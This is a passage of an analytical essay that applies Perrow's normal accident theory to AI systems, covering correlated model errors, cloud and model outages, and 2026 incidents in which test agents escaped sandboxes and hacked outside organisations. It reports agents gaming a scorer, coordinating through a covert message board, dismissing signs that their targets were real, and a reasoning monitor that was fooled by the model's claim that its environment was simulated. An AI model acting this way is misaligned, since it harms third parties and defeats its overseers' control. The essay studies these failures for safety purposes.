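Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise that number above 2.6. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings.

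Voting among models has given mixed results. Kohli's panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member. On Colombian law, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best model, even though at least one of the 15 was right 98.4 percent of the time.

Voting worked better for computer programs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) combined programs that twelve models had written for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the average success rate from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30 percent of the possible gain.

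*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated with AI agents a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers had separately written the same missile-defence program. The programmers' versions had failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict, and so did the agents' versions. When 48 AI-written versions were tested on a million inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with an expected 115. Voting among three versions nevertheless cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, so the task itself was partly the cause.

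People who read the same instructions also make the same mistakes, but perhaps less often than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts from three rival models on 568 questions and reports an average error correlation of 0.77. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3, but the humans did not answer the same questions as the models, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

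A firm can find some of the mistakes its models share without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models to judge pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. The method can't detect cases where both models confidently accept the false statement and reject the true one, and these cases are probably more dangerous.

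### Two outages

Loss of service is easier to study than shared error because everyone can see it. On October 19 and 20, 2025, an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, cut people off from ChatGPT, the AI search engine Perplexity, Disney+, Snapchat and Venmo, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025). The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* also lists Signal, Slack, Zoom and thousands of other sites and apps. Full recovery took more than 15 hours from the first detection, according to PPC Land.

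According to Amazon's analysis, reported by InfoQ (2025), the cause was a hidden defect in software that automatically manages network addresses for DynamoDB, an AWS database. Other AWS services depended on DynamoDB, so most services in the company's Northern Virginia region also failed, though no AI model was faulty.

Only customers who had prepared could switch. Databases set up to copy themselves across several regions were almost unaffected, according to *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Akamai, which competes with AWS, reports that other customers had written instructions for switching by hand, but the instructions relied on AWS controls that were also down. Its account fits Perrow's point that tightly coupled systems have substitutes only where somebody has designed them in.

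The second outage was at a model provider. On August 24, 2026, Anthropic's Claude began to fail at about midnight US Eastern time and was still failing more than two hours later (Sharma, 2026, *You're not alone*). The outage affected the chatbot, Claude Code, Cowork and the interface that other companies' software uses (Kanchwala, *Claude Was Down For Thousands, Including Users In India*). The tracking site Downdetector received over 1,300 reports from the US and more than 180 from India, probably from a small fraction of the people affected. Anthropic restored the service later that day.

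Several Claude models, including Mythos 5, Fable 5 and Opus 5, failed at once, so switching to another Anthropic model didn't solve the problem. Customers with a working connection to another company's model could have used that model instead.

Outages like this are fairly common but short. Outage.Report's *Is Claude down?*, which relies partly on user reports, counted 17 incidents in the year to August 2026, averaging 49 minutes each. Together they lasted 14 hours, which is about 0.16 percent of the year and roughly as long as the single AWS outage.

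An outage would do little damage to either of the invented deployments. The office worker would type her letters herself. The retailer's shop would keep running on its existing code, unless the agent had stopped halfway through a change to the order database. An outage would do more damage to a company that had replaced its whole customer-service team with a model.

### Substitutes

Customers can choose among many models of similar ability. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. That model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese. A firm that cannot use Chinese models could turn to Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. Neither gap matters much for drafting letters. An open-weight model also keeps working if its developer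 shuts down, provided the firm has machines to run it on.

Many businesses already spread their work among providers. Chen describes a growing layer of routing software that chooses a model for each request by cost, speed and reliability. Such software can also send requests to another provider during an outage.

Switching is harder for agents than for chat, because an agent acts on its own reading of its instructions. If the retailer has never tested a second model, it may be safer to wait out a 49-minute outage than to let an untested agent change live orders. One customer can easily move to a rival, but if a very large provider failed, its customers would all turn to the same few rivals at once and might overload their servers.

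Competing AI providers can also depend on the same cloud supplier. During the AWS outage, ChatGPT and Perplexity were both down, so switching from one to the other would not have helped. A firm that wants a second provider as protection needs to know where that provider's servers are, which the provider may not disclose.

A customer can even lose access to a model that still works. The Pentagon designated Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. An appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*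 (November 2026). Engineers cannot end this kind of exclusion, and it may last for years, so a customer that has to comply needs a permanent replacement. However, it affects fewer customers than an outage, and court proceedings give them more warning than a crash does.

Good substitutes exist for the service, at least for customers who prepare, and they are probably improving, but they are much weaker as substitutes for the model's judgment because they make many of the same mistakes.

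### Concentration and modularity

Perrow's answer to common dependencies was to divide large systems into modules that can fail separately. He argued in *Getting to Catastrophe* that this makes them less interactively complex and less tightly coupled, because a failure in one module does not spread and people can test each module on its own. Vertical integration, in which one organisation runs every stage, has the opposite effect.

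Perrow illustrated the argument with the American textile industry of the nineteenth century. In New England, a few huge mills controlled everything from the water supply to the workers' housing, and a fire, flood or recession could be disastrous. Philadelphia's industry was just as large but consisted of small firms, and when one ran out of orders, its workers moved to another nearby. Perrow also saw a loss of modularity in finance. After the Great Depression, the US forced banks to separate their commercial and investment businesses, but from 1999 one firm could do both. He believed this magnified the risks before the crash of 2008. He did not regard the crash as a normal accident, because people in finance had ignored years of warnings.

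The textile example also shows a limit of modularity. Both regions declined when foreign competitors arrived, because modularity doesn't protect against a threat that affects every module in the same way. Similarly, having separate AI providers limits the damage fairly well when one company's servers fail, but much less when a confusing question misleads every model.

Concentration also lets a provider correct a fault for every user at once, an advantage missing from Perrow's argument. OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update from everyone in about a day because it controlled the only copy. If thousands of firms each run their own copy of an open-weight model, no provider can change it without their knowledge, but each firm has to find and correct any fault by itself.

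Governments may not be able to reverse concentration. In *Risky business*, a 2007 review of Perrow's *The Next Catastrophe* in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Lewis Branscomb accepted that centralisation had weakened resilience. But he thought even Perrow's more modest goal, to "reduce the size of the targets", would remain unattainable unless companies and regulators changed their priorities.

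### Where the shared model belongs

The ratings are again judgments, and the table includes only the marks that do most to determine the position.

| Mark | Rating for the shared model |
|---|---|
| Common-mode connections | High: every product depends on the same model |
| Interconnected subsystems | Low: most of the products do not affect each other |
| Multiple interacting controls | High: a change in training or settings can combine with others and reach many products |
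| Indirect information | High: the provider may learn of a fault only from scattered complaints |
| Limited understanding | High: nobody knows everything that customers do with the model |
| No delays | Medium: a letter can wait, but a customer-service chat cannot |
| Substitutes only if designed in | Medium: rivals exist, but a customer has to connect and test them beforehand |

The shared model belongs right of centre on complexity, but somewhat left of the operations agent, because most products that use it are separate from one another. That could change as products start calling each other. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents from different organisations can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can reach.

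The system of firms that share a model belongs near the middle of the chart on coupling. Its coupling would be tighter if most firms had no second provider and no staff who could do the work, and looser if most firms regularly practised switching. The chart position describes the whole group of users, so one well-prepared firm can be much more loosely coupled than the system.

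## Checking the placement against incidents of 2025 and 2026

If the operations agent belongs on the right of the chart and above the middle, real agents like it should sometimes have accidents in which separate failures combine and confuse the people in charge. Products like the drafting assistant should hardly ever have such accidents. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed six cases in which their agents had broken into other organisations' computers. The disclosures are detailed enough to compare the cases with Perrow's definition.

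### Four questions

Perrow was concerned with interactions that "no designer could have expected and no operator comprehend", in systems whose staff were trying hard to be safe. An analyst can turn this into four questions about an accident:

1. Were there several separate failures?
2. Was their interaction unforeseen?
3. Was it incomprehensible while it mattered?
4. Had everyone taken care?

An incident is a system accident if the answer to all four questions is yes. If the answer to either of the first two is no, it is a component failure accident. Carelessness rules out a system accident even when the other answers are yes. Perrow excluded Bhopal, Chernobyl and Fukushima because management had failed.

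The questions need rules, or analysts will answer them to suit themselves. For the first, it makes sense to count causes rather than consequences, so one wrong setting that affects four test runs is one failure. For the third, a failure to understand a problem is evidence of complexity only if people studied it. Hindsight is most likely to distort answers to the fourth, because someone can always name a precaution that would have helped. A fairer standard is whether the organisation left out a precaution it already used elsewhere or ignored a warning.

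The GPT-4o update of 2025 fails the fourth question because OpenAI released it despite its testers' doubts. Anthropic's three service faults that year mostly fail the second question because they were independent of one another.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well the agents could attack software. The main source is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

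The test, called ExploitGym, had 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, some of which may have had no solution. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and did not intend the agents to reach the internet or communicate with one another. But all the sandboxes could use one internal service that supplied software packages, and it had faults that nobody knew about.

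The trouble began in training, two months before the break-in. On May 12, an agent left a note on the package service asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found such notes and left their own, and the service became an improvised message board. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams noticed some of these messages and some forbidden internet access.

On July 4, the agents' activity overloaded the package service and it stopped working. The security team opened an incident the next day, fixed a weakness and later rebuilt the service. The rebuild also erased the message board, but the people leading the response did not know the board existed. OpenAI restarted its tests, and by July 8 the agents had a new board.

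Within days, agents were running code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and had obtained a limited amount of private data. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and into one of OpenAI's own research clusters. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), which reports an investigation by METR.

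Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it. On July 19, OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity, and on July 20 it connected the intrusion to its agents. That was ten days after agents had found a way into Hugging Face accounts and more than two months after the first note.

The agents gained nothing by it. Most of them already had the answer to their task by cheating, but a public description of the test had led them to believe that the scoring software would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the software did not check this. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, independently examined the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked across the whole test,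 and that they then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it.

Several parts of this incident fit Perrow's theory well. A shared service connected agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. A difference between two versions of a scoring program, harmless on its own, helped keep the attack going for days. The security team fixed one problem without seeing the larger one behind it, much as the Three Mile Island operators responded to a reading that did not show what they thought it did.

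The case does not meet the condition that the operator took enough care. OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning, and used it on many training runs and most of its staff's coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's August version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The warning from late May also never reached the people who needed it in July.

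### Anthropic's four intrusions

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three intrusions found in this search, and Anthropic added a fourth in a September assessment.

All four incidents happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. According to its instructions, the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The instructions also did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

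| Model | How far it spread | What the model did about signs that its target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | One company, including a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed its malicious software package, and a security company's database | Dismissed them and carried on |
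| An internal research model | One company's application, after a scan of about 9,000 targets | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Several outside systems | Had earlier tried to abort its task and could not |

The intrusions went unnoticed for a long time. The earliest of the first three dated from April, and Anthropic found all three on July 24. The Opus 4.6 case dated from January and came to light in August. Two of the three companies in the first group had not noticed the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third.

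In the Opus 4.7 case, the model deleted some of a real company's records, which also makes it the clearest example here of an agent damaging a company's live data. The partner had invented a target company for the exercise, and its name happened to match a real company's website address. The match would have been harmless if the internet connection had been closed, but it was open, and when the model could not reach its fictional target, it found the real company and attacked that instead.

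The incidents fit Perrow's first two questions, because two mistakes that looked harmless became harmful together. But the result was not hard to understand. The model's written reasoning recorded what it was doing, and once Anthropic's staff read the records, they found all three cases within a day. Anthropic lists checks of internet access and live monitoring among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. These were component failure accidents, and they lasted for months because nobody was monitoring the model.

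The Mythos 5 case includes a common-mode failure, which is harder to dismiss. Anthropic later tested whether its newer monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, would have caught the first three intrusions. They missed the Mythos 5 case because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this. The same mistaken belief therefore caused both the model's judgment and the check on it to fail. A different set of monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

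### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, not to take part in a hacking exercise. On June 19, 2026, the agent tried to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, failed, and then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. It retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything.

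OpenAI's security team reviewed billions of agent runs and had documented the breach by August 12. It emailed Services Australia on September 10, using an address meant for tips from the public. Staff there first saw the email almost 36 hours later, 84 days after the breach. The prime minister's office first heard of the breach nine days after the email.

On the known facts, the breach was simple. An agent without the usual safeguards exploited a weakness in the portal. The confusion came afterwards. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that the government's procedures were well designed for malicious attacks but not for identifying a novel incident of this kind. Officials were unsure how novel it was, so they did not consider the wider implications early. The review also judged OpenAI's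 first disclosure inadequate in timing and method.

### The test applied

| Case | Several separate failures? | Interaction unforeseen? | Incomprehensible while it mattered? | Had everyone taken care? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes: flaws in a shared service, unsolvable tasks, agents that cheated and missing monitors | Mostly: one team had seen early signs | Partly: the security team investigated in July and missed the message board | No: existing monitors were off |
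| Opus 4.7 and the deleted records | Yes: an open connection and a shared name | Yes, though simple checks would have found either mistake | No: the records were clear, but nobody read them | No |
| Mythos 5 and the software package | Yes: an open connection and a model that explained away the evidence | Partly: Anthropic had seen milder forms of such reasoning | Unclear: nobody was watching, and one type of monitor would have missed it | No |
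| Anthropic's other two | Yes: an open connection and models that attacked outside systems | No: a model with a target and a connection may use both | No | No |
| Medicare portal | Yes: a weak portal and an agent without the usual safeguards | No | No: nobody looked for weeks | No |

None of the cases is a system accident by this test. The Hugging Face case comes closest, and an analyst who ignored the fourth question could reasonably call it one.

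The cases offer some support for the placement on complexity. Every one involved an agent with tools, and the most confusing one involved many agents sharing a service. They provide little evidence about the drafting assistant, because the companies searched for intrusions, which a program that writes letters cannot carry out.

The evidence on coupling is mixed. The attack on Hugging Face lasted for days, and OpenAI began to shut down the tests on the day of the alert. OpenAI had more time to act than a reactor's operators would, but didn't know it needed to. Mythos 5's software package left less time to respond. It was public for only about an hour, and 15 systems had run it before the software library's automatic security removed it. Both cases are consistent with a position above the middle but well below a nuclear plant. They also suggest that the time people take to notice a problem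 matters more than the agent's speed.

### What caused the incidents

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes two very different explanations of these incidents. Many people in cybersecurity blame companies for neglecting basic precautions, while much of the AI safety community considers the incidents a failure of alignment, meaning that the agents' aims differed from what their developers intended.

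Kapoor and Narayanan mostly side with the security specialists. They argue that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. In Perrow's terms, being preventable makes it a component failure accident.

That conclusion is probably right, but the argument for it is slightly incomplete, because an ordinary precaution can stop an accident that nobody foresaw. Three Mile Island would have stayed minor if the pumps had kept running, yet Perrow still counted it as a system accident. Similarly, good isolation and monitoring would have stopped the agents whether or not anyone had imagined a message board on a package service. A known precaution therefore shows that more care could have prevented the accident, but not that anyone could have anticipated the interaction.

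Kapoor and Narayanan also don't think the problem is solved. They expect known methods to keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest in better methods. They admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing.

The alignment reading of the Hugging Face incident starts with what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI identified four patterns that contributed to the incident: agents cheated to get a higher score, persisted at tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. In one exchange, an agent recognised that it should not harm a real company's systems and paused. Another agent then posted a message on a shared board telling it to go ahead, and it did. Other agents read the board and refused to take part.

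Perrow's scheme does not handle this well, because it assumes that dangerous combinations of failures come together by chance. An agent that fails by one route tries another, so it can search for a dangerous combination, and a thousand agents that share notes can search much faster. A risk estimate that treats the failures as independent would then be far too low. The agent also does not fit easily among Perrow's six kinds of component. It resembles an operator, but the operators at Three Mile Island were trying to protect the plant and misunderstood its condition, while many of the agents at Hugging Face understood fairly well that they were outside their task.

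In Williams and Yampolskiy's method, the analyst imagines that a hostile person controls the AI. This method suits such cases better, even though the agents were trying to score well on a test rather than do harm.

Anthropic's explanation has shifted between the two readings. In July, it described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. By September, it thought it had relied too much on the models' statements, and instead blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

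The change followed experiments in which Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded better, and was much less likely to proceed when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. In a simulated version of its exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The internal model that stopped by itself may have done so by chance, since it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the same situation.

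Differences that large between models are good evidence that the agents' dispositions matter, but their surroundings matter too. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when it added ChatGPT's surrounding instructions and software. Anthropic still believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been isolated as planned.

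Isolation alone isn't enough, because many useful agents need the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its own four cases is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to attack anything. The Medicare breach gives some reason to doubt this, at least for other companies' models, because that agent was researching spending.

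In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) object to explanations that stop at the agent. They argue that when an agent deletes a live system, people had set its permissions, designed its training and approved its deployment. In the table above, "the agent misbehaved" may be a true answer to the first question, but it leaves out the people who decided what the agent could access.

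The two explanations are compatible, because the damage in these cases required both an agent with a tendency to cheat and a sandbox with a hole in it. Much of the dispute is about which failure to fix first.

In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, draws a different lesson from the Hugging Face incident. He was struck that the agents pursued their goal in ways no human colleague would have. He expects companies to let agents respond first when a live system breaks, and he thinks the agents will usually succeed. But a controller has to be complex to handle many kinds of fault, and its complexity makes the whole system harder to understand when the controller can't fix one. Supporters of the idea assume that an agent will call a person when it gets stuck, but Hochstein worries that it will call too late, after its own repairs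 have made the fault worse. He also doubts that better models will help people predict what an agent will do.

Such an accident could get four yeses. The original fault and the agent's repairs would be separate failures, their combination would be new to everyone, and the engineers might have followed every sensible rule. None of the six cases is of this kind, so it remains a forecast. The closest example is the July 4 outage, when agents overloaded a service they depended on and the people who repaired it did not know what the agents had been using it for.

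### Limits of the sample

In all six cases, the agents ran without some of the safeguards used in public products, and at least five of the cases happened during tests of hacking ability. The cases are therefore a poor guide to how often a customer's agent would do the same thing. They may also understate the harm, because a test has no customers or orders of its own to disrupt.

The companies also decided what to look for and what to publish. Anthropic's first search missed the Opus 4.6 case, so it widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. Its July post left out Opus 4.7's deletion of records, which appeared only in the September assessment. OpenAI did not confirm another incident, in which its agents took over a wiki, until Reuters reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives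 had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) identifies matters that OpenAI had still not disclosed after publishing its long account of the break-in.

METR has proposed that AI companies log these incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, including why the agents acted as they did. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more cases across the major AI companies. Even a complete log would mostly cover AI developers. A retailer whose agent corrupted a day of orders could restore a backup and tell nobody, so the accidents most relevant to the operations agent are the least likely to become public.

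The lack of a clear system accident so far is weak evidence that AI won't have them. If system accidents made up 5 to 10 percent of AI accidents, as Perrow estimated for US nuclear plants, a sample of six would have a 53 to 74 percent chance of containing none. An analyst would need 29 to 59 accidents to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one system accident. These figures assume that the accidents are independent, but four of the six came from exercises with the same partner and the same open connection.

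## How much weight a place on the chart can bear

Six AI incidents are too few to confirm or refute a placement, so confidence in it depends on how consistently people can rate a system and how well Perrow's theory has held up in other industries.

### Rating without a scale

Because neither axis has a unit, two careful raters can put the same product in different places. Perrow also saw a danger of circular reasoning. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) quotes a footnote in which he admitted he might have inferred some ratings from a rough idea of how often each kind of system had accidents. An analyst who knows a system has few accidents may assume it is simple or loosely coupled, and then look for evidence of that.

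With AI, the same mistake can run in the opposite direction. A rater who has just read about the Hugging Face break-in may mark every agent as highly complex because of it. The placement would then seem to have predicted the break-in.

Leveson and colleagues also object that Perrow rated whole industries, although designs within an industry differ. Perrow put space missions in the complex, tightly coupled corner, but Leveson and colleagues say that spacecraft designers use very conservative, loosely coupled designs. The same objection applies to rating AI agents as a group. Two retailers could run the same model with the same tools but differ in coupling, because one holds every refund for a day and the other pays at once.

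Their next objection is that accident records don't match the chart. Commercial aircraft rarely crash, although Perrow put them in the dangerous corner, while mining has always been dangerous but sits lower on the chart. These examples are weaker than they seem because the theory predicts system accidents, not accidents in general. They also cite chemical plants as dangerous examples of manufacturing, which Perrow rated low, but he plotted chemical plants separately, in the dangerous corner. Still, if ordinary accident rates can't count against the theory, its supporters need to identify other evidence that could.

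Better measurement would help. Sammarco tested whether numbers could replace some of the judgment by having 32 volunteers use two versions of a simulated office lighting system, one more complex than the other. The volunteers found the simpler version more predictable, easier to observe and easier to use. Five of the 15 proposed measures of complexity were related to these opinions.

The 15 measures covered only three of Perrow's marks: interconnected subsystems, common-mode connections and multiple controls. The experiment also involved one system and no accidents. It suggests that people can measure part of interactive complexity, but not that a higher score means more accidents.

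### Hopkins's objections

Hopkins (1999), in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objected more broadly that the theory covers only a very small class of accidents and that its vague concepts make it unclear which ones. Hopkins also argued that the theory appears to be wrong in some crucial respects and has little relevance to policy. Later attempts to expand it with ideas about power and interest groups had, according to Hopkins, actually replaced it.

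The AI incidents illustrate the first two complaints. None of the six qualified as a system accident, and the verdict on the Hugging Face case depends on how strictly an analyst applies the condition that everyone took care.

Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, accepts that few accidents are normal accidents but does not consider this a defect, because other theories can explain the rest. Downer treats the normal accident as an ideal type, a pure form that real events resemble to varying degrees, so an argument about one case does not undermine the concept. Downer also thinks the theory matters for policy because it shows that some accidents cannot be prevented and that the only complete protection is not to build certain systems.

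This is a better defense of the concept than of a placement on the chart. An ideal type can be useful even if no real accident matches it exactly. But placing the operations agent above and to the right of the drafting assistant implies that the agent is more likely to have system accidents, and only evidence about real systems can support that claim.

Downer also describes a kind of unavoidable accident that the chart misses. In 1988 an eighteen-foot strip of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, and a flight attendant died. Its designers had divided the metal skin into small panels to contain any tear. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches, and engineers believed that no crack could grow from an undetectable size to that length between two inspections. Laboratory tests and decades of experience supported this belief. But tiny cracks along a row of rivets suddenly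 joined into one longer than 40 inches.

Only one major part failed, and it failed from a known cause, so in Perrow's terms this was a component failure accident and preventable in principle. Downer disagrees because the engineers' belief was well founded but still wrong. Downer calls such events epistemic accidents and expects more of them in highly innovative systems. Frontier AI is certainly such a system, so a low position on the chart does not guarantee that care can prevent every serious accident. An epistemic accident could happen even with the drafting assistant, if thorough tests had given the office good reason to trust it with a kind of letter that it gets wrong.

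### Wolf's refineries

Few researchers have tested the theory with numbers. *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) describes one such test and notes that there had been very few since Perrow's book came out in 1984. In 2005, Sammarco knew of only one earlier attempt to turn the theory into measurements, Frederick Wolf's doctoral study of 36 petroleum refineries that operated from 1992 to 1997.

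Wolf modelled a refinery as a set of processes connected by pipes. The pipes meet at nodes, where staff monitor and control quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature. The complexity index is the largest number of states the refinery could be in. To calculate it, Wolf multiplied together the number of possible states of every quantity at every node of every process:

C = ∏ Qᵢⱼₖ,

where Qᵢⱼₖ is the number of possible states of quantity *k* at node *j* of process *i*.

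Suppose a process has two nodes with three quantities each, and each quantity can be low, normal or high. The process then has 3⁶ = 729 possible states, and a refinery with ten such processes has 729¹⁰, or about 4 × 10²⁸.

Wolf judged coupling by the type of production. Continuous processes counted as tightly coupled because they run in a fixed order with little slack, and batch and semi-continuous processes as looser because their timing and order are more flexible.

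Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more fires, explosions and accidental releases of hazardous material. That supports Perrow, but a single corroded pipe can also cause a fire or a release, so the result does not show that system accidents in particular were more common.

The index rises with the number of connections, as it should, but also with size. A large refinery would score higher than a small one even if its processes ran in a simple line. Large refineries also have more equipment that can leak, so unless the comparison allows for size, a theory of plain component failures would predict much the same result. Sammarco (2003), in *A Normal Accident Theory-Based Complexity Assessment Methodology for Safety-Related Embedded Computer Systems*, points out that the index is specific to refineries. For AI, the nearest equivalent might be a model's parameter count, which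 would repeat the mistake of treating size as complexity.

A later study, Wolf's *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), examined 70 US refineries and found a statistically significant relationship between the resources available to a refinery and its accidental releases. Wolf concluded that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the production process. *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety* reports a similar relationship after controlling for complexity and coupling, but it covers the same number of refineries in the same years, so it is probably not an independent test.

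If Wolf is right, the retailer could tighten the coupling of its operations agent just by cutting the number of engineers who watch it. A rating made before the cuts would be out of date, even though the software had not changed.

### High reliability theory

Perrow's main opponents started from organisations that seemed to contradict him. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grids and other hazardous operations that had few serious accidents. They concluded that an organisation can avoid system accidents if its people behave in the right way. Karl Weick and two colleagues later identified five habits of such organisations, which Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, summarises:

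- They look for kinds of failure they have never seen, and take a quiet period as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.
- They distrust simple explanations and bring in people with different expertise.
- A small group always keeps track of what the system is doing.
- Teams practise improvising solutions to surprises.
- Anyone can raise an alarm and stop work, and news of a near miss spreads through the whole organisation.

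OpenAI lacked the last of these habits in 2026. One team warned about agents exchanging messages, but the warning did not reach the people who needed it six weeks later.

If high reliability theory is correct, a place in the dangerous corner reveals little about how safe an organisation is. Dulac and colleagues reply that the organisations in the high reliability studies were neither interactively complex nor tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. The researchers watched aircraft carriers in peacetime, when crews could delay or divert aircraft and cancel flights in bad weather. La Porte and a co-author wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", but nobody knows a system that is complex in Perrow's sense that well. On this reading, the good safety records fit his theory because they come from fairly simple systems with plenty of slack.

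Dulac and colleagues also question how the researchers decided which organisations were highly reliable. Roberts counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have had a catastrophe tens of thousands of times and did not. But a hazardous operation could fail at almost any second, so nearly every organisation would pass. Dulac and colleagues would instead compare accident rates for the same activity over the same period. They add that landing on a carrier has a relatively high accident rate.

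Calling a system loosely coupled after seeing its good record comes close to the circular reasoning Perrow warned about. Dulac and colleagues mostly avoid this by pointing to features an analyst could have checked beforehand, such as the option to divert an aircraft. Their reply also limits what AI companies can take from high reliability theory. The five habits would probably prevent many component failures, but no developer has nearly complete technical knowledge of its models.

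Dietterich applied the theory to AI and concluded that nobody should deploy AI where the people around it cannot achieve high reliability. One example was face recognition at 15 public events in South Wales, which led police to 234 people with outstanding warrants but also raised 2,451 false alarms. Dietterich thought careful checks could make such a system reliable, but not if the same software ran on the body camera of an officer facing an armed suspect. The two cases differ in how much time there is to check an alarm, which is a matter of coupling. The habits of a reliable organisation therefore seem to need some slack to work.

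### Sagan and the nuclear near misses

Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the safety record of US nuclear forces, especially during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. He called this a tough test for normal accident theory, since nobody has ever set off a nuclear weapon by accident. According to Sammarco, Sagan found strong support for the theory, contrary to what he had believed at the start.

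His evidence consisted largely of near misses. As Leveson and colleagues observe, these may show either how lucky the United States was or how well its defences worked. One way to decide is to check whether a safeguard designed for that kind of failure stopped each event, or whether a coincidence did. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded is a mixed case, because a designed safeguard removed it, but only after other systems had installed it.

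### Software written far from its users

Perrow and the high reliability researchers both concentrate on systems already in use. In *Machine Failing* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2024), Ding argues that military software accidents often begin years earlier, when contractors write programs with little input from the people who will operate them. Under the "waterfall" method, which US defence projects commonly follow, operators mostly comment at the end, when it is too late or too expensive to make major changes.

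In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking plane might. Aegis did not display how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so the crew had to compare readings taken at different times. In the 1970s, an engineer with combat experience on similar ships had argued unsuccessfully for displaying that rate.

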